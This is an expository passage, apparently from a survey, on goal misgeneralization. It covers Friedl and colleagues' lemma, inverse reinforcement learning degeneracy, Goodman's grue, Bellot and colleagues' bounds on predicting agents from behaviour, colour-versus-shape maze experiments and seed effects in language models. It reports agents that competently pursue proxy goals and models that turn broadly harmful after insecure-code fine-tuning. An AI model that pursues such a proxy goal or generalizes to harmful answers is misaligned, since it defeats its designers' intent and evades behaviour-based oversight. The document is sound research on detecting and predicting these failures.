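The Bayesian version concerns an observer of an agent that already exists. Friedl and colleagues prove a related result about designers who have yet to train one. In Lemma 1, they assume that the training environment is ambiguous, in the sense they define, between the training objective $U$ and another goal $\tilde U$ that substantially diverges from it. They also assume that the training strategy (the objective, the sampling of data and the algorithm) may output any agent that acts optimally on the training distributions. Under these assumptions, the strategy may output an agent that misgeneralizes.

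The proof constructs an agent that acts optimally for the proxy goal $\tilde U$ on every distribution. Because $\tilde U$ and the intended goal $U$ have the same optimal policies on each training distribution, this agent is also optimal for $U$ throughout training, so it is one of the agents the strategy may output. By the divergence assumption, it performs very badly according to $U$ on some distribution. That distribution must lie outside training, since the agent is optimal for $U$ on every training distribution. The agent is therefore capable in training but competently pursues the wrong goal on a distribution outside it.

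Even a correct training objective cannot ensure that an agent learns the intended goal. An auctioneer has an easier problem. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding one's true valuation is the best strategy, so the auctioneer needs no insight into the bidders' characters. Friedl and colleagues explain that the auctioneer takes the bidders' desires as given and arranges the situation to reward honesty, while training has to shape what the agent pursues in a way that carries over to situations where nobody is giving out rewards.

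In the corridor, if the designers had rewarded the agent for entering cell 5 instead of for reaching the coin, every reward in training would have had the same size and come at the same step. With the same random seed, the algorithm would therefore have produced an identical network, because the designers' intentions affect the agent only through the numbers that the algorithm receives.

The word "may" appears in both the lemma's assumption and its conclusion. In an appendix, Friedl and colleagues define a training strategy as indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know," the algorithm may output either. The lemma is therefore about what developers can rule out. It assigns no probability to misgeneralization, which could have a one-in-a-billion chance or be nearly certain. Since an agent that pursues $U$ everywhere is also optimal in training, the strategy may also produce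 the agent that the designers want, but performance in training cannot guarantee that it has.

A developer can be indifferent in this sense even when training is much more likely to produce one goal than the other. Langosco's group trained CoinRun agents from several random seeds, and the agents consistently ran to the end of the level. The training method had strongly favored the proxy all along, but nobody knew it. A developer who has read those results is no longer indifferent about CoinRun, so the lemma's assumption no longer applies.

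The lemma also covers only agents that are exactly optimal in training, whereas real agents make mistakes. The assumption that a strategy may output *any* optimal agent is generous, since no network of the relevant size may ever learn some of these agents. The proof needs only one of them, the agent that pursues $\tilde U$, so the practical question is whether training could produce that agent. Langosco and colleagues similarly describe two conditions for goal misgeneralization as necessary but "by no means sufficient." Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy must correlate with the reward in training but not afterwards.

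### Inferring a reward from behavior

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning identified this problem decades ago. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) trace it to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell, who observed that even perfect information about an agent's optimal behavior does not identify its reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Russell characterized the set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and called the large size of this set "degeneracy".

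Amin and Singh describe the set of reward functions that fit the observed behavior geometrically. Each observed policy in a known environment puts linear constraints on the reward function, so the reward functions that fit form a solid with flat faces in a space with one dimension per state. Observing a policy in a second environment adds new constraints, which can remove part of the solid. Watching the same policy in the same environment again only repeats the old constraints, so the solid stays the same, just as the observer's odds stayed at 3 to 7.

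Ng and Russell still needed their algorithms to return one answer, so they proposed heuristics for choosing from the set. These favor the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from inferior ones. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as requiring the expert's total reward to exceed that of any alternative policy by a margin. In the corridor with the coin in cell 5, every policy earns the same return under the coin goal as under the cell 5 goal, so the margins are identical and the heuristic cannot choose between the two goals. Amin and Singh note that even when a heuristic does select one reward function, a second experiment can show that the choice was wrong.

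*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* still calls the problem of inferring rewards from behavior ill-posed. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that behavior identifies the reward only up to a "state-dependent potential," even when the observer knows what the agent does in every state, knows how the environment works, and assumes that the agent takes better actions more often, according to a fixed formula.

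A potential assigns a number to each state. For each action, the agent receives an extra reward equal to the discounted number of the state it enters minus the number of the state it leaves. In a task that never ends, the discounted sum of these extra rewards along any path depends only on where the agent started, so they don't affect its choices.

The extra payments can matter a great deal if the environment changes. If the numbers in the corridor rise from left to right, the payments favor pressing "right" over pressing "left," but an agent that receives them behaves exactly like one that does not. Suppose we then swap the two buttons, so that pressing "right" moves the agent left, but leave each payment attached to the same button in the same cell. The agent without the extra payments will learn to press "left" and reach the coin. If the extra payments are large enough, the other agent's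 best policy is to keep pressing "right" and stay at the far left forever. One agent pursued a place and the other, in effect, pursued a button, but their behavior in the original corridor could not have shown this difference.

Every known remedy requires information that behavior in a single environment does not provide. Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, resolve the ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that the reward can be identified exactly if the observer already knows of a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. These results assume that the observer sees the agent act in every state. Someone watching the corridor agent train sees only the states with the coin in cell 5, and so has much less information.

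### Green, grue and the charge of proving too much

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the most general version of the problem in the 1950s. Every emerald examined so far is green, which seems to be good evidence that the next one will be green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before some future time $t$ and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is also grue. The hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after $t$.

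Goodman showed that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time. Let "grue" mean green if observed before $t$ and blue otherwise, and let "bleen" mean blue if observed before $t$ and green otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would define "green" as grue if observed before $t$ and bleen otherwise, so for them "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a time. The definitions are symmetrical, so no rule of inference based only on their form can favor one pair over the other. The description-length prior has the same problem, since it gives grue the larger weight in a language with a short word for "grue".

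This suggests the objection that the numbered argument proves too much. The intended goal always has a rival that fits the training behavior equally well. "Collect the coin until 2040, then avoid it" fits every CoinRun training episode, and so does "collect the coin in the levels used for training and stand still in all others." If the existence of such rivals were enough to block a prediction, nobody could predict anything about coins, emeralds or tomorrow's sunrise. People regularly predict such things successfully, so the argument must have gone wrong somewhere.

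But the argument also needs premise 4, that nothing else favors either goal, and this premise is false for grue-like rivals. People know a lot about minerals, and none of it suggests that an emerald's color depends on when somebody first looks at it. Likewise, an ordinary CoinRun agent sees no calendar and no record of which levels it trained on, so it would struggle to act on either of the strange goals above. Reaching the end of the level is a different kind of rival. "Go right" is a natural thing for an agent to learn in a game where going right always leads to reward. It differs from the intended goal in levels that a designer might well create, and researchers have watched agents follow it.

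This reply seems right, but it should not rest on how natural a hypothesis sounds. "Stand still in unfamiliar levels" sounds as contrived as grue. It would have been a terrible prediction for agents trained on 100,000 CoinRun levels, which finished almost every new level, but less wrong for agents trained on only 100 levels, which failed many new ones. Only the training differed, so whether a rival hypothesis deserves serious weight is an empirical question about what networks learn from particular data.

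A preference for simple hypotheses, the usual protection against grue, may not help here either. It favors "green" over "grue," but "go right" is arguably simpler than "find the small yellow object, wherever it is, and go there." Langosco and colleagues expect learned proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, partly because they may use simpler features. If so, the habit of mind that protects people from absurd predictions about emeralds would point them toward the proxy. (What does make a network settle on one goal is a separate matter, and a large one.)

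Appealing to observed cases weakens part of the argument. Once researchers have seen many CoinRun agents run past the coin, an observer has strong reason to expect the next one to do the same. Premise 4 then fails for CoinRun too, this time in favor of the proxy, so the conclusion that neither prediction is favored no longer holds. But the observer's confidence comes from what other agents did in other levels. The new agent's own training record still gives no reason to favor either prediction, and that part of the argument needs only premises 1 to 3.

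So the argument is strongest when a rival goal is plausible and nobody has yet seen how similar agents behave when the goals conflict. A designer with a new game or a new kind of system is often in that position. How much the designer should worry depends on the prior probability of each goal. With a 30/70 split, it is alarming that training behavior fits both goals equally well, but if there were independent grounds for putting the intended goal at 999,999 in a million, an uninformative training record would do no harm.

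### Unknown to the observer, fixed in the agent

The agent's goal is settled before the coin moves. When training stops, the network's parameters stop changing, and they determine the probability of every action for every picture the agent could see, including pictures of levels that nobody has generated yet. Friedl and colleagues define an agent accordingly, as a map from every distribution to a policy. On the day its training ended, the CoinRun agent would already have run past a coin in the middle of a level, but nobody could have predicted this from its training record.

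Before training starts, a designer trying to predict how the agent will generalize faces randomness as well as a lack of evidence. The network's initial parameters and the levels used in training are random, so two runs of the same training program can in principle produce agents that generalize differently. A designer whose agent keeps learning after release also faces both problems, because the agent's parameters continue to change.

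Some agents may have no single goal, even when their behavior is fixed. The maze network that Mini and colleagues examined reached the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, so neither "cheese" nor "corner" describes it well.

The parameters already determine which goal will generalize, so evidence other than training behavior could reveal it. The argument does not rule this out, because Premise 1 limits the evidence to behavior in training. The impossibility result of Friedl and colleagues is likewise about training strategies that depend only on what the agent does. They leave feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings, to future work. An observer who could read the agent's goal from its network could tell whether it was the intended goal or the proxy.

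## What training behavior can still rule out

The coin and the end of the level are only two of the many goals a CoinRun agent might have, and most of the others do not fit its behavior in training. A single walk down the five-cell corridor made "stop in cell 3" very unlikely. So an observer can often rule out some goals without knowing which one the agent has, and that may be enough to predict some of what it will do in new situations.

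### The goals that remain

In inverse reinforcement learning, the feasible set is the set of reward functions that fit an expert's behavior. If the expert is optimal, this set includes the true reward function, as *Reward Compatibility* (2025) explains, so an observer can rule out every reward function outside it.

*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact test of whether a goal is consistent with an expert's behavior. In every state, the expert's action must be at least as good as any other, assuming the expert then carries on as usual. In the corridor with the coin in cell 5, where reaching the coin ends the episode, "avoid the coin" can be written as a reward of −1 for touching it. The agent steps from cell 4 into cell 5 and gets −1. Waiting one step first would have discounted the penalty to −0.9, so the goal fails the test. "Stand still," with a reward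 of 1 for every step without moving, also fails because the agent earned nothing on its walk and could have earned something by pausing.

The same reasoning applies to CoinRun. A level times out after 1,000 steps, according to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, so an agent with the goal of avoiding the coin could have waited for the timeout. Well-trained agents instead collected the coin in almost every level.

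If applied strictly, the test would also rule out the intended goal, because even good CoinRun agents sometimes die. *Reward Compatibility* therefore includes a second definition for somewhat suboptimal experts. With a modest allowance for mistakes, "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both stay in the set, because an agent that dies on the way loses the same reward under either goal. Keeping "avoid the coin" in the set would require an unreasonably large allowance.

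Suppose the observer of the corridor has narrowed the list to two goals, the coin and cell 5, and assumes that the agent pursues one of them everywhere. If the agent starts in cell 1 and the coin is in cell 3, both goals are to the right, so the observer can predict that the agent will first step right. If the agent starts in cell 3 and the coin is in cell 2, the coin is to the left and cell 5 is to the right. The observer can't predict which way the agent will move, but can rule out that it will stay where it is.

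More of the same training doesn't shorten the list of goals that fit the behavior, and *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about evaluations of language models. A different kind of data can help. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) cites a result that adding demonstrations from suboptimal demonstrators can shrink the feasible set, which is the set of reward functions consistent with the demonstrations.

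The assumption that the agent pursues one goal everywhere rules out grue-like goals such as "collect the coin at the end of a level and avoid it anywhere else." Without some assumption connecting the training levels to new ones, we can't use training behavior to rule out any behavior on the new levels.

### Beliefs that fit the training data

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can rule out under a different assumption, that an AI system chooses its actions as if it consulted an internal causal model. The model consists of variables and rules for how each one depends on the others and on hidden factors. The variables include the system's decision $D$, the inputs $C$ that it sees before deciding, and a utility $Y$ between 0 and 1. The system takes whichever decision has the highest expected utility under the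 model. Its "beliefs" are whatever follows from the model, which only has to match the system's behavior and need not resemble anything inside the network.

A causal model also implies what would happen if someone set a variable to a value, overriding the rule that normally determines it. This is called an intervention, and setting the variable $Z$ to the value $z$ is written $do(z)$.

A system is grounded in its training environment if its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision it could take in that environment. In symbols, $\hat P_d(V)=P_d(V)$ for every decision $d$, where $V$ is the set of all variables, $P_d$ gives the true probabilities after decision $d$, and $\hat P_d$ gives the model's probabilities. Bellot and colleagues think it may be reasonable to assume this of a system that learned by reinforcement in that environment. A grounded system can still be wrong about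 interventions that never happened in training.

The observer knows the utility, what followed from each decision in training, and what is about to change. For the data to cover every decision, the system must have tried each option at least occasionally. Many internal models will fit these data. For any two decisions $d$ and $d^*$, the preference gap $\Delta_{d>d^*}$ in a given model is the expected utility of $d$ after the change minus that of $d^*$. If the gap is positive in every model that fits, the system will not choose $d^*$. The system is weakly predictable if the observer can exclude at least one decision in this way, and strongly predictable if the observer can exclude all but one. The two definitions are equivalent when there are only two options.

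### Two models, opposite treatments

The paper's running example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and tries to make patients recover. A blood-pressure variable $Z$, equal to 0 or 1, also affects recovery. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can observe directly. The AI then treats patients who all take a second drug that sets $Z$ to 1.

Two models agree on everything in training but disagree about those new patients. Each pair of entries in the table shows whether the patient recovers with treatment 0 and with treatment 1.

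| Patient type | $Z$ in training | Training, both models | $Z$ set to 1, model A | $Z$ set to 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no, yes | no, yes | no, yes |
| 2 | 0 | no, yes | no, no | yes, no |
| 3 | 0 | yes, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| 4 | 1 | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| 5 | 0 | no, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| Share who recover | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

An AI with model A would give the new patients treatment 1, and an AI with model B would give them treatment 0. Both are grounded, and both would have preferred treatment 1 for the average patient in training.

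The models agree on types 1 and 4, whose $Z$ was already 1, so the second drug changes nothing for them. These patients are 40 percent of the total, and all of them recover with treatment 1 and half with treatment 0. Training gives no information about what the second drug would do to the other 60 percent. A grounded AI could therefore expect treatment 1 to cure anywhere from 40 to 100 percent of the new patients, and treatment 0 anywhere from 20 to 80 percent.

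The preference gap of treatment 1 over treatment 0 could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, which is the gap in Model B. The gap of treatment 0 over treatment 1 could be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Neither lower bound is above zero, so the observer can't exclude either treatment. Training has still narrowed the possibilities a little, since both bounds would be −1 without data.

### When a decision drops out

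Theorem 1 of Bellot and colleagues generalizes this calculation. It covers a system that is grounded in training and sees inputs $c$ when an intervention sets $Z$ to $z$. For each decision $d$, let $p_d$ be the share of training cases with $Z=z$ when the system takes $d$, let $a_d$ be the share with both $Z=z$ and the inputs $c$, and let $m_d$ be the average utility in those latter cases. The observer can exclude $d^*$ if and only if some other decision $d$ satisfies

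$$\frac{a_d\,m_d}{a_d+1-p_d}>\frac{a_{d^*}\,m_{d^*}+1-p_{d^*}}{a_{d^*}+1-p_{d^*}}.$$

The first fraction is the lowest utility the system could expect from $d$, and the second is the highest it could expect from $d^*$. The observer excludes $d^*$ when the first fraction is greater than the second.

The formula becomes much simpler if the decision has no influence on $Z$ or on the inputs, because both decisions then have the same $a$ and the same $p$. Writing $m$ and $m^*$ for the two average utilities, the condition is

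$$a\,(m-m^*)>1-p.$$

The left-hand side is the advantage that training showed, weighted by how often the relevant cases came up. The right-hand side is the share of training in which the new condition was absent, where the system could believe anything. A decision is therefore easier to exclude if the new condition was common in training. Because utilities lie between 0 and 1 and $a$ can't exceed $p$, the observer can exclude a decision only if the condition held in more than half of training.

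In the medical example, $a$ and $p$ are both 0.4 and the advantage of treatment 1 is 0.5, so the left-hand side is 0.2 and the right-hand side is 0.6. The observer therefore cannot exclude treatment 0. With the same recovery rates, the observer could exclude it only if $p$ exceeded two-thirds. If 90 percent of the training patients had had $Z=1$, the two sides would be 0.45 and 0.1, and every grounded AI would choose treatment 1.

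### Stronger and weaker assumptions

Theorem 2 covers systems grounded in several environments. Suppose the new patients will take the second drug and follow a fixed diet, and the AI has already trained on patients whose diet was fixed by a clinical trial. That leaves only the blood pressure to guess about. Bellot and colleagues prove that adding environments of this sort never loosens the bounds and can tighten them.

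Theorem 3 covers a system that learns that the mechanism behind $Z$ has changed, but not how. The observer then can't rule out anything, whatever the training data were. The proof sorts patients into those who never recover, those who recover only if $Z$ is 1, those who recover only if $Z$ is 0, and those who always recover. Training data can't distinguish patients who always recover from those who recover only if $Z$ has the value observed in training. The system might therefore believe that the change gives every patient the wrong value of $Z$ under one treatment and the right value under the other, so the preference gap could be anything from −1 to 1.

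Theorem 4 assumes the system also knows the distribution of its inputs after the change. If the system learns that $Z$ will be 1 for 90 percent of an older group of patients, the gap for treatment 1 can't fall below −0.55, but the bound for treatment 0 is still −1. These bounds are not tight, so the system may be more predictable than they suggest.

Two further results cover less idealized AIs. If the AI's model matches the training probabilities only approximately, the observer has to consider every model within the permitted error, so the bounds get wider. If the AI overlooks utility differences smaller than some $\lambda$, the observer can exclude a decision only when the utility gap exceeds $\lambda$ in every model that fits.

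The last relaxation is closest to the problem of proxy goals. The AI may have learned to pursue some other quantity $Y^*$ that overlaps with recovery, such as its own notion of a healthy patient. Bellot and colleagues assume that at least a share $\alpha$ of the training patients who had $Z=1$ and recovered also count as healthy by that notion. The lower bound for each treatment is then $\alpha$ times the share of patients who had $Z=1$ and recovered with it, minus 1. Even with $\alpha=1$, the bound for treatment 1 is −0.6, lower than the −0.4 for a known utility, because the assumption does not restrict how the AI scores patients who did not recover.

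| What the observer assumes | Lower bound, treatment 1 over 0 | Lower bound, treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Known utility, exact grounding, $Z$ set to 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but grounding only to within 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Unknown change after which 90% have $Z=1$ | −0.55 | −1 |
| Unknown change, no further information | −1 | −1 |
| Proxy with $\alpha=0.9$, $Z$ set to 1 | −0.64 | −0.82 |
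| Proxy with $\alpha=0$, $Z$ set to 1 | −1 | −1 |

Knowing the causal structure can rule out more than any of this. Suppose the observer could establish that no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and recovery, and that the AI's model reflects this. Patients whose $Z$ the drug sets to 1 would then respond like those whose $Z$ was 1 already. The AI would expect treatment 1 to cure all of them and treatment 0 to cure half, so it would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues prove that a weaker version of this assumption gives strictly tighter bounds.

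They also ask what training behavior shows about a system's beliefs on harm and fairness. The data limit beliefs about harm. In the medical example, 40 percent of patients recover with treatment 0 and 40 percent fail to recover with treatment 1, so the AI could believe that anywhere from none to 40 percent of patients would recover with treatment 0 but not with treatment 1. The data don't help with fairness, in the sense that a person's outcome would have been the same had they belonged to another group, because a belief in perfect fairness is compatible with any behavior.

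### When the goal is unknown too

Theorem 1 uses the outcomes of each treatment in training but not the AI's choice of treatment, because the observer already knows what the AI wants and could have worked out the choice from that. Since the calculation takes the goal as an input, it can't be used to find out what the goal is.

Experiments that reveal an agent's beliefs usually depend on knowing its goal. In *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) describes an agent that picks one of two treatments when a hidden variable decides which one works. An experimenter raises the probability that the variable equals 1 and notes where the agent switches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that treatment A works only if the variable is 1, treatment B works only if it is 0, and the agent switches from B to A at a probability of 0.4. If the agent values all cures equally, it must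 believe that A is 1.5 times as effective when the variable is 1 as B is when the variable is 0. But it would switch at the same point if it thought the two were equally effective and valued a cure by A 1.5 times as much. Levine concludes that nobody can recover both the goal and the beliefs from behavior without further assumptions.

Even when an agent's goals are known, its behavior reliably reveals its expectations only about particular actions in particular states. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) study agents that receive an explicit goal and ask how accurately their choices reveal what they expect each action to lead to. When an agent demonstrably does well on goals that depend on a particular action in a particular state, its choices closely determine its estimate of the outcome. If it performs optimally on sequences of up to nine subgoals, the estimate is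 within 0.05 of the true probability. Outside those cases, a model that fits the agent's behavior can differ substantially from the real environment.

In CoinRun, the new condition is a coin in the middle of the level, which never happened in training. With $a$ and $p$ both zero, the condition in Theorem 1 requires 0 to be greater than 1. So even an observer who knew that the agent wanted the coin couldn't use the theorem to rule out the agent running past it, since coins in the middle might be worthless under the agent's model. Such a model is implausible, but the bounds treat all models that fit the data equally. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible limitation of their approach. They also warn that their bounds may be unreliable where feedback is important, as it is in a game where every move changes what the agent sees next.

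The relaxation for proxies doesn't help with CoinRun either. Friedl and colleagues point out that it covers only proxies that are statistically correlated with the real utility when the environment shifts. The formula requires agreement in training cases where the new condition already held. CoinRun's training had no such cases, so the lower bound is −1 again.

To rule out anything in the new levels, the observer therefore has to assume again that the agent pursues the same goal there as in training. That assumption is reasonable for an agent with a fixed network that handles new levels well, and it rules out "avoid the coin" and "stand still" but not "go right." An observer could have predicted that the agent would head right and dodge the hazards, as Langosco and colleagues' agents did, but not whether it would go out of its way for the coin.

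## What selects a goal when the training data do not

Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level fit the CoinRun agent's training data equally well. But training doesn't choose between them at random, since repeated runs produced the same proxy. Researchers use the term "inductive bias" for the tendency of a network and training method to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. An observer who knew the inductive bias would have the missing prior, so Premise 4 would be false and the observer could predict what the agent will do in new levels.

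### Reasons to expect a proxy

Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralization depends mostly on inductive bias, because its other preconditions are easy to meet. Almost every real problem calls for varied training, and complex environments are full of proxies. They suggest that an agent may learn a proxy because it depends on simpler features than the intended goal, or because it is denser, meaning that the agent comes across it more often. In CoinRun, an agent can make progress to the right at almost every step but can touch the coin only once.

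Training can produce a learner that pursues a proxy goal, much as evolution selects for descendants but produced people who care more about food and love than about having descendants. Earlier work found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy reward. A learner with such limits may therefore do better in training by pursuing the proxy.

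The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* gives a geometric reason to expect simple goals. A network's parameters are a point in a space with millions of dimensions. If a simple goal requires fewer parameters to have particular values, the networks that pursue it fill a region with more dimensions. Training is then more likely to reach that region, as a dart is more likely to hit a sheet of paper than a thread. The post suggests that agents therefore learn the simplest goal that succeeds in training, but it includes no experiments.

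A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more. In one of the post's examples, an agent earns reward for chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. It first learns to chop every tree it can, and only later learns to stop when about six remain. The agent ends up with the more complicated behavior because it earns more reward. If two goals earn the same reward, nothing pushes the agent away from whichever it learned first.

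Both ideas need a way to tell which goal is simpler, or which comes first, for a particular network, and this is hard to do.

### The yellow line

In CoinRun and the cheese maze, the proxy was a place. In another maze experiment, Langosco's group rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line at a random spot in each maze, so its position could not serve as a proxy. For the test, they replaced the line with two objects, a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the right color and the right shape. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the only way to the gem led through the red line).

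The agent misgeneralized if its designers wanted it to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow things.

An obvious explanation is that networks favor color, since every pixel carries its color directly, while a network has to work out a shape from several pixels. If so, an observer could use this inductive bias to help predict which goal a network would learn in games that nobody has tested.

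### A thousand agents in a smaller maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, checked this explanation by training more than 1,000 agents. They first found a flaw in the original experiment. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it, which made the line vanish about half the time and the gem about 20 percent of the time. In many test mazes, the agent couldn't have chosen the red line because the line wasn't visible.

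They therefore built a simpler version with a five-by-five maze that has no dead ends, and redrew the objects in pure colors that stay visible. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. The first agent they trained to reach a yellow line again preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

The experimenters next trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial parameters and the training levels. Each agent played the same 1,000 test levels. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference and navigated just as well. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. A general preference for color over shape can't explain this result, because neither test line was yellow.

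Ramanauskas and Şimşek's proposed explanation starts with the agent's input, a picture stored as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line in either the red grid or the green one.

| Object | Red grid | Green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | visible | visible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible |
| Red line | visible | invisible |
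| Green line | invisible | visible |

Given a choice between a gem and a red line, an agent that learned to find the line in the green grid detects only the gem, so it goes there and appears to choose by color. If the line is green, the agent detects both objects and tends to go to the line. An agent that relies on the red grid does the reverse. Either grid works perfectly in training, and the choice between them is arbitrary.

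To test this, the researchers trained 100 new agents in mazes with plain black backgrounds, because the original textures contain more of some colors than others. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split about evenly, though many had no strong preference. As expected, an agent's preference for the green line over the red one predicted its preference for the yellow gem over the red line, accounting for 56 percent of the variation ($R^2 = 0.56$).

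Much of the agents' behavior remains unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which doesn't fit an agent that looks only at the green grid. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. Only one grid shows that line, so the researchers expected no misgeneralization. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split roughly evenly, and the researchers say they cannot explain why.

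Finally, they trained 512 agents, differing only in their random seeds, to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were lines of a single pure color.

### Odds for the next agent

These experiments do provide a prior. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 of 100 agents from one training program go for the gem. Then a sensible forecast is a 90 percent chance that the next agent from that program will too, and that agent's good behavior in training won't change the forecast. If a company copies this agent into a million products, all the copies will have the same goal, with a 90 percent chance that it is the gem and a 10 percent chance that it is the line.

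Rare outcomes are easy to miss. If one run in 512 produces an odd preference, a researcher who trains 100 agents has about an 82 percent chance of never seeing it. Even if all 100 agents pursue the intended goal, the true failure rate could be nearly 3 percent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that nobody could afford such experiments on the largest AI models.

The prior is also narrow. It came from one maze, one network design and one set of test objects, and changing the color of the test line was enough to reverse many agents' choices. Building it also required testing the 100 earlier agents in levels where the two goals call for different behavior, and anyone who has such levels can test the new agent in them directly.

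Machine-learning researchers had described this problem before the first goal misgeneralization experiments. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They retrained systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed. The retrained models scored about the same on held-out data but differed on stress tests of behavior that those data do not cover.

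D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a conflict built into the data. They cite a network that diagnosed skin lesions by relying heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so a network had to use it to get the best score, and every retrained network would have the same defect.

In CoinRun, an agent that pursues the coin gets a perfect training score, so the training procedure is underspecified. Yet agents trained from different seeds all ran to the end of the level. Agreement across seeds therefore doesn't show that the training data determined the goal. It can also come from a strong inductive bias, which may favor the proxy.

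### Seeds and starting points in language models

Small language models show the same pattern when two grammar rules fit their training data. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, English speakers move the main auxiliary verb to the front and get "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that always moves the first auxiliary would produce "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" In many simpler sentences the main auxiliary is also the first, so both rules give the right answer.

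Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained models from 50 random seeds on questions where the two rules agree. Every model reached 100 percent accuracy on new sentences of that kind. They varied only a side task, in which the model copied statements. All 50 models failed to learn the correct rule when none of the copied statements had a clause between subject and verb, like "who doesn't sing" above, but the models strongly favored that rule when all of the statements had one.

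Copying a sentence never involves moving an auxiliary, so the side task contained no example on which the two rules disagree. Training on it still changed which rule the models learned. Inductive bias about one task can therefore depend on data from another, and a designer who knows only the ambiguous task doesn't have enough information to predict which rule a model will learn.

With mixtures of the two kinds of copied sentence, the seed mattered more. The runs that settled scored close to either 100 percent or 0 percent on questions where the rules differ. Other runs kept swinging between the rules during training while their scores on the ambiguous questions stayed steady, so the rule those models ended up following depended on when training stopped.

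The random seed may matter less for larger models. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into one group that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed, but as size increased, most runs ended up in the successful group. Addition has one right answer, so this result doesn't show that larger models would converge on the intended goal when a proxy fits the training data equally well.

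Much of the variation in language models comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of general text, before fine-tuning adapts it with a smaller set of examples. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their random seeds. They then fine-tuned each model on a new kind of geometry question. These questions involved cities in the Americas only, or cities in the rest of the world only, and the test questions mixed the two.

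Accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, although the median model reached 0.89 on new questions like those used in fine-tuning. Pretraining scores hardly helped to predict which models would generalize well. Only two of the 27 models with the best pretraining scores did, about as many as expected by chance. For most models, changing the fine-tuning seed made much less difference than changing the pretraining seed.

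Yang and Park then trained weak models to imitate a strong one. When two weak models learned to match its outputs, they agreed with it more often but generalized no better. When the researchers pulled the weak models' internal activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output) toward those of the strong model, accuracy on the mixed questions rose to 0.28 and 0.27. So the strong model generalized because of something inside the network that the weak models did not learn from its ordinary behavior. Of the 15 good models, 7 also scored in the top tenth on a simple internal measurement taken before fine-tuning. This supports looking inside networks for evidence about how they will generalize, though the evidence here was far from reliable.

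The starting point also affects emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful examples, such as computer code with security holes, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The examples fit both a narrow lesson (write insecure code) and a broad one (be harmful). Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, applied the same insecure-code fine-tuning to copies of a model saved at different points in its pretraining. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the effect changed direction repeatedly over pretraining.

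The same researchers showed models a series of sums whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, then asked for 68 − 60. Continuing the sequence gives 4, and doing the arithmetic gives 8. OLMo3-32B, an open language model, got 81 percent of such questions right after 2.17 trillion words or word fragments of pretraining, none after 2.19 trillion, and about 82 percent after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on common benchmarks were stable throughout.

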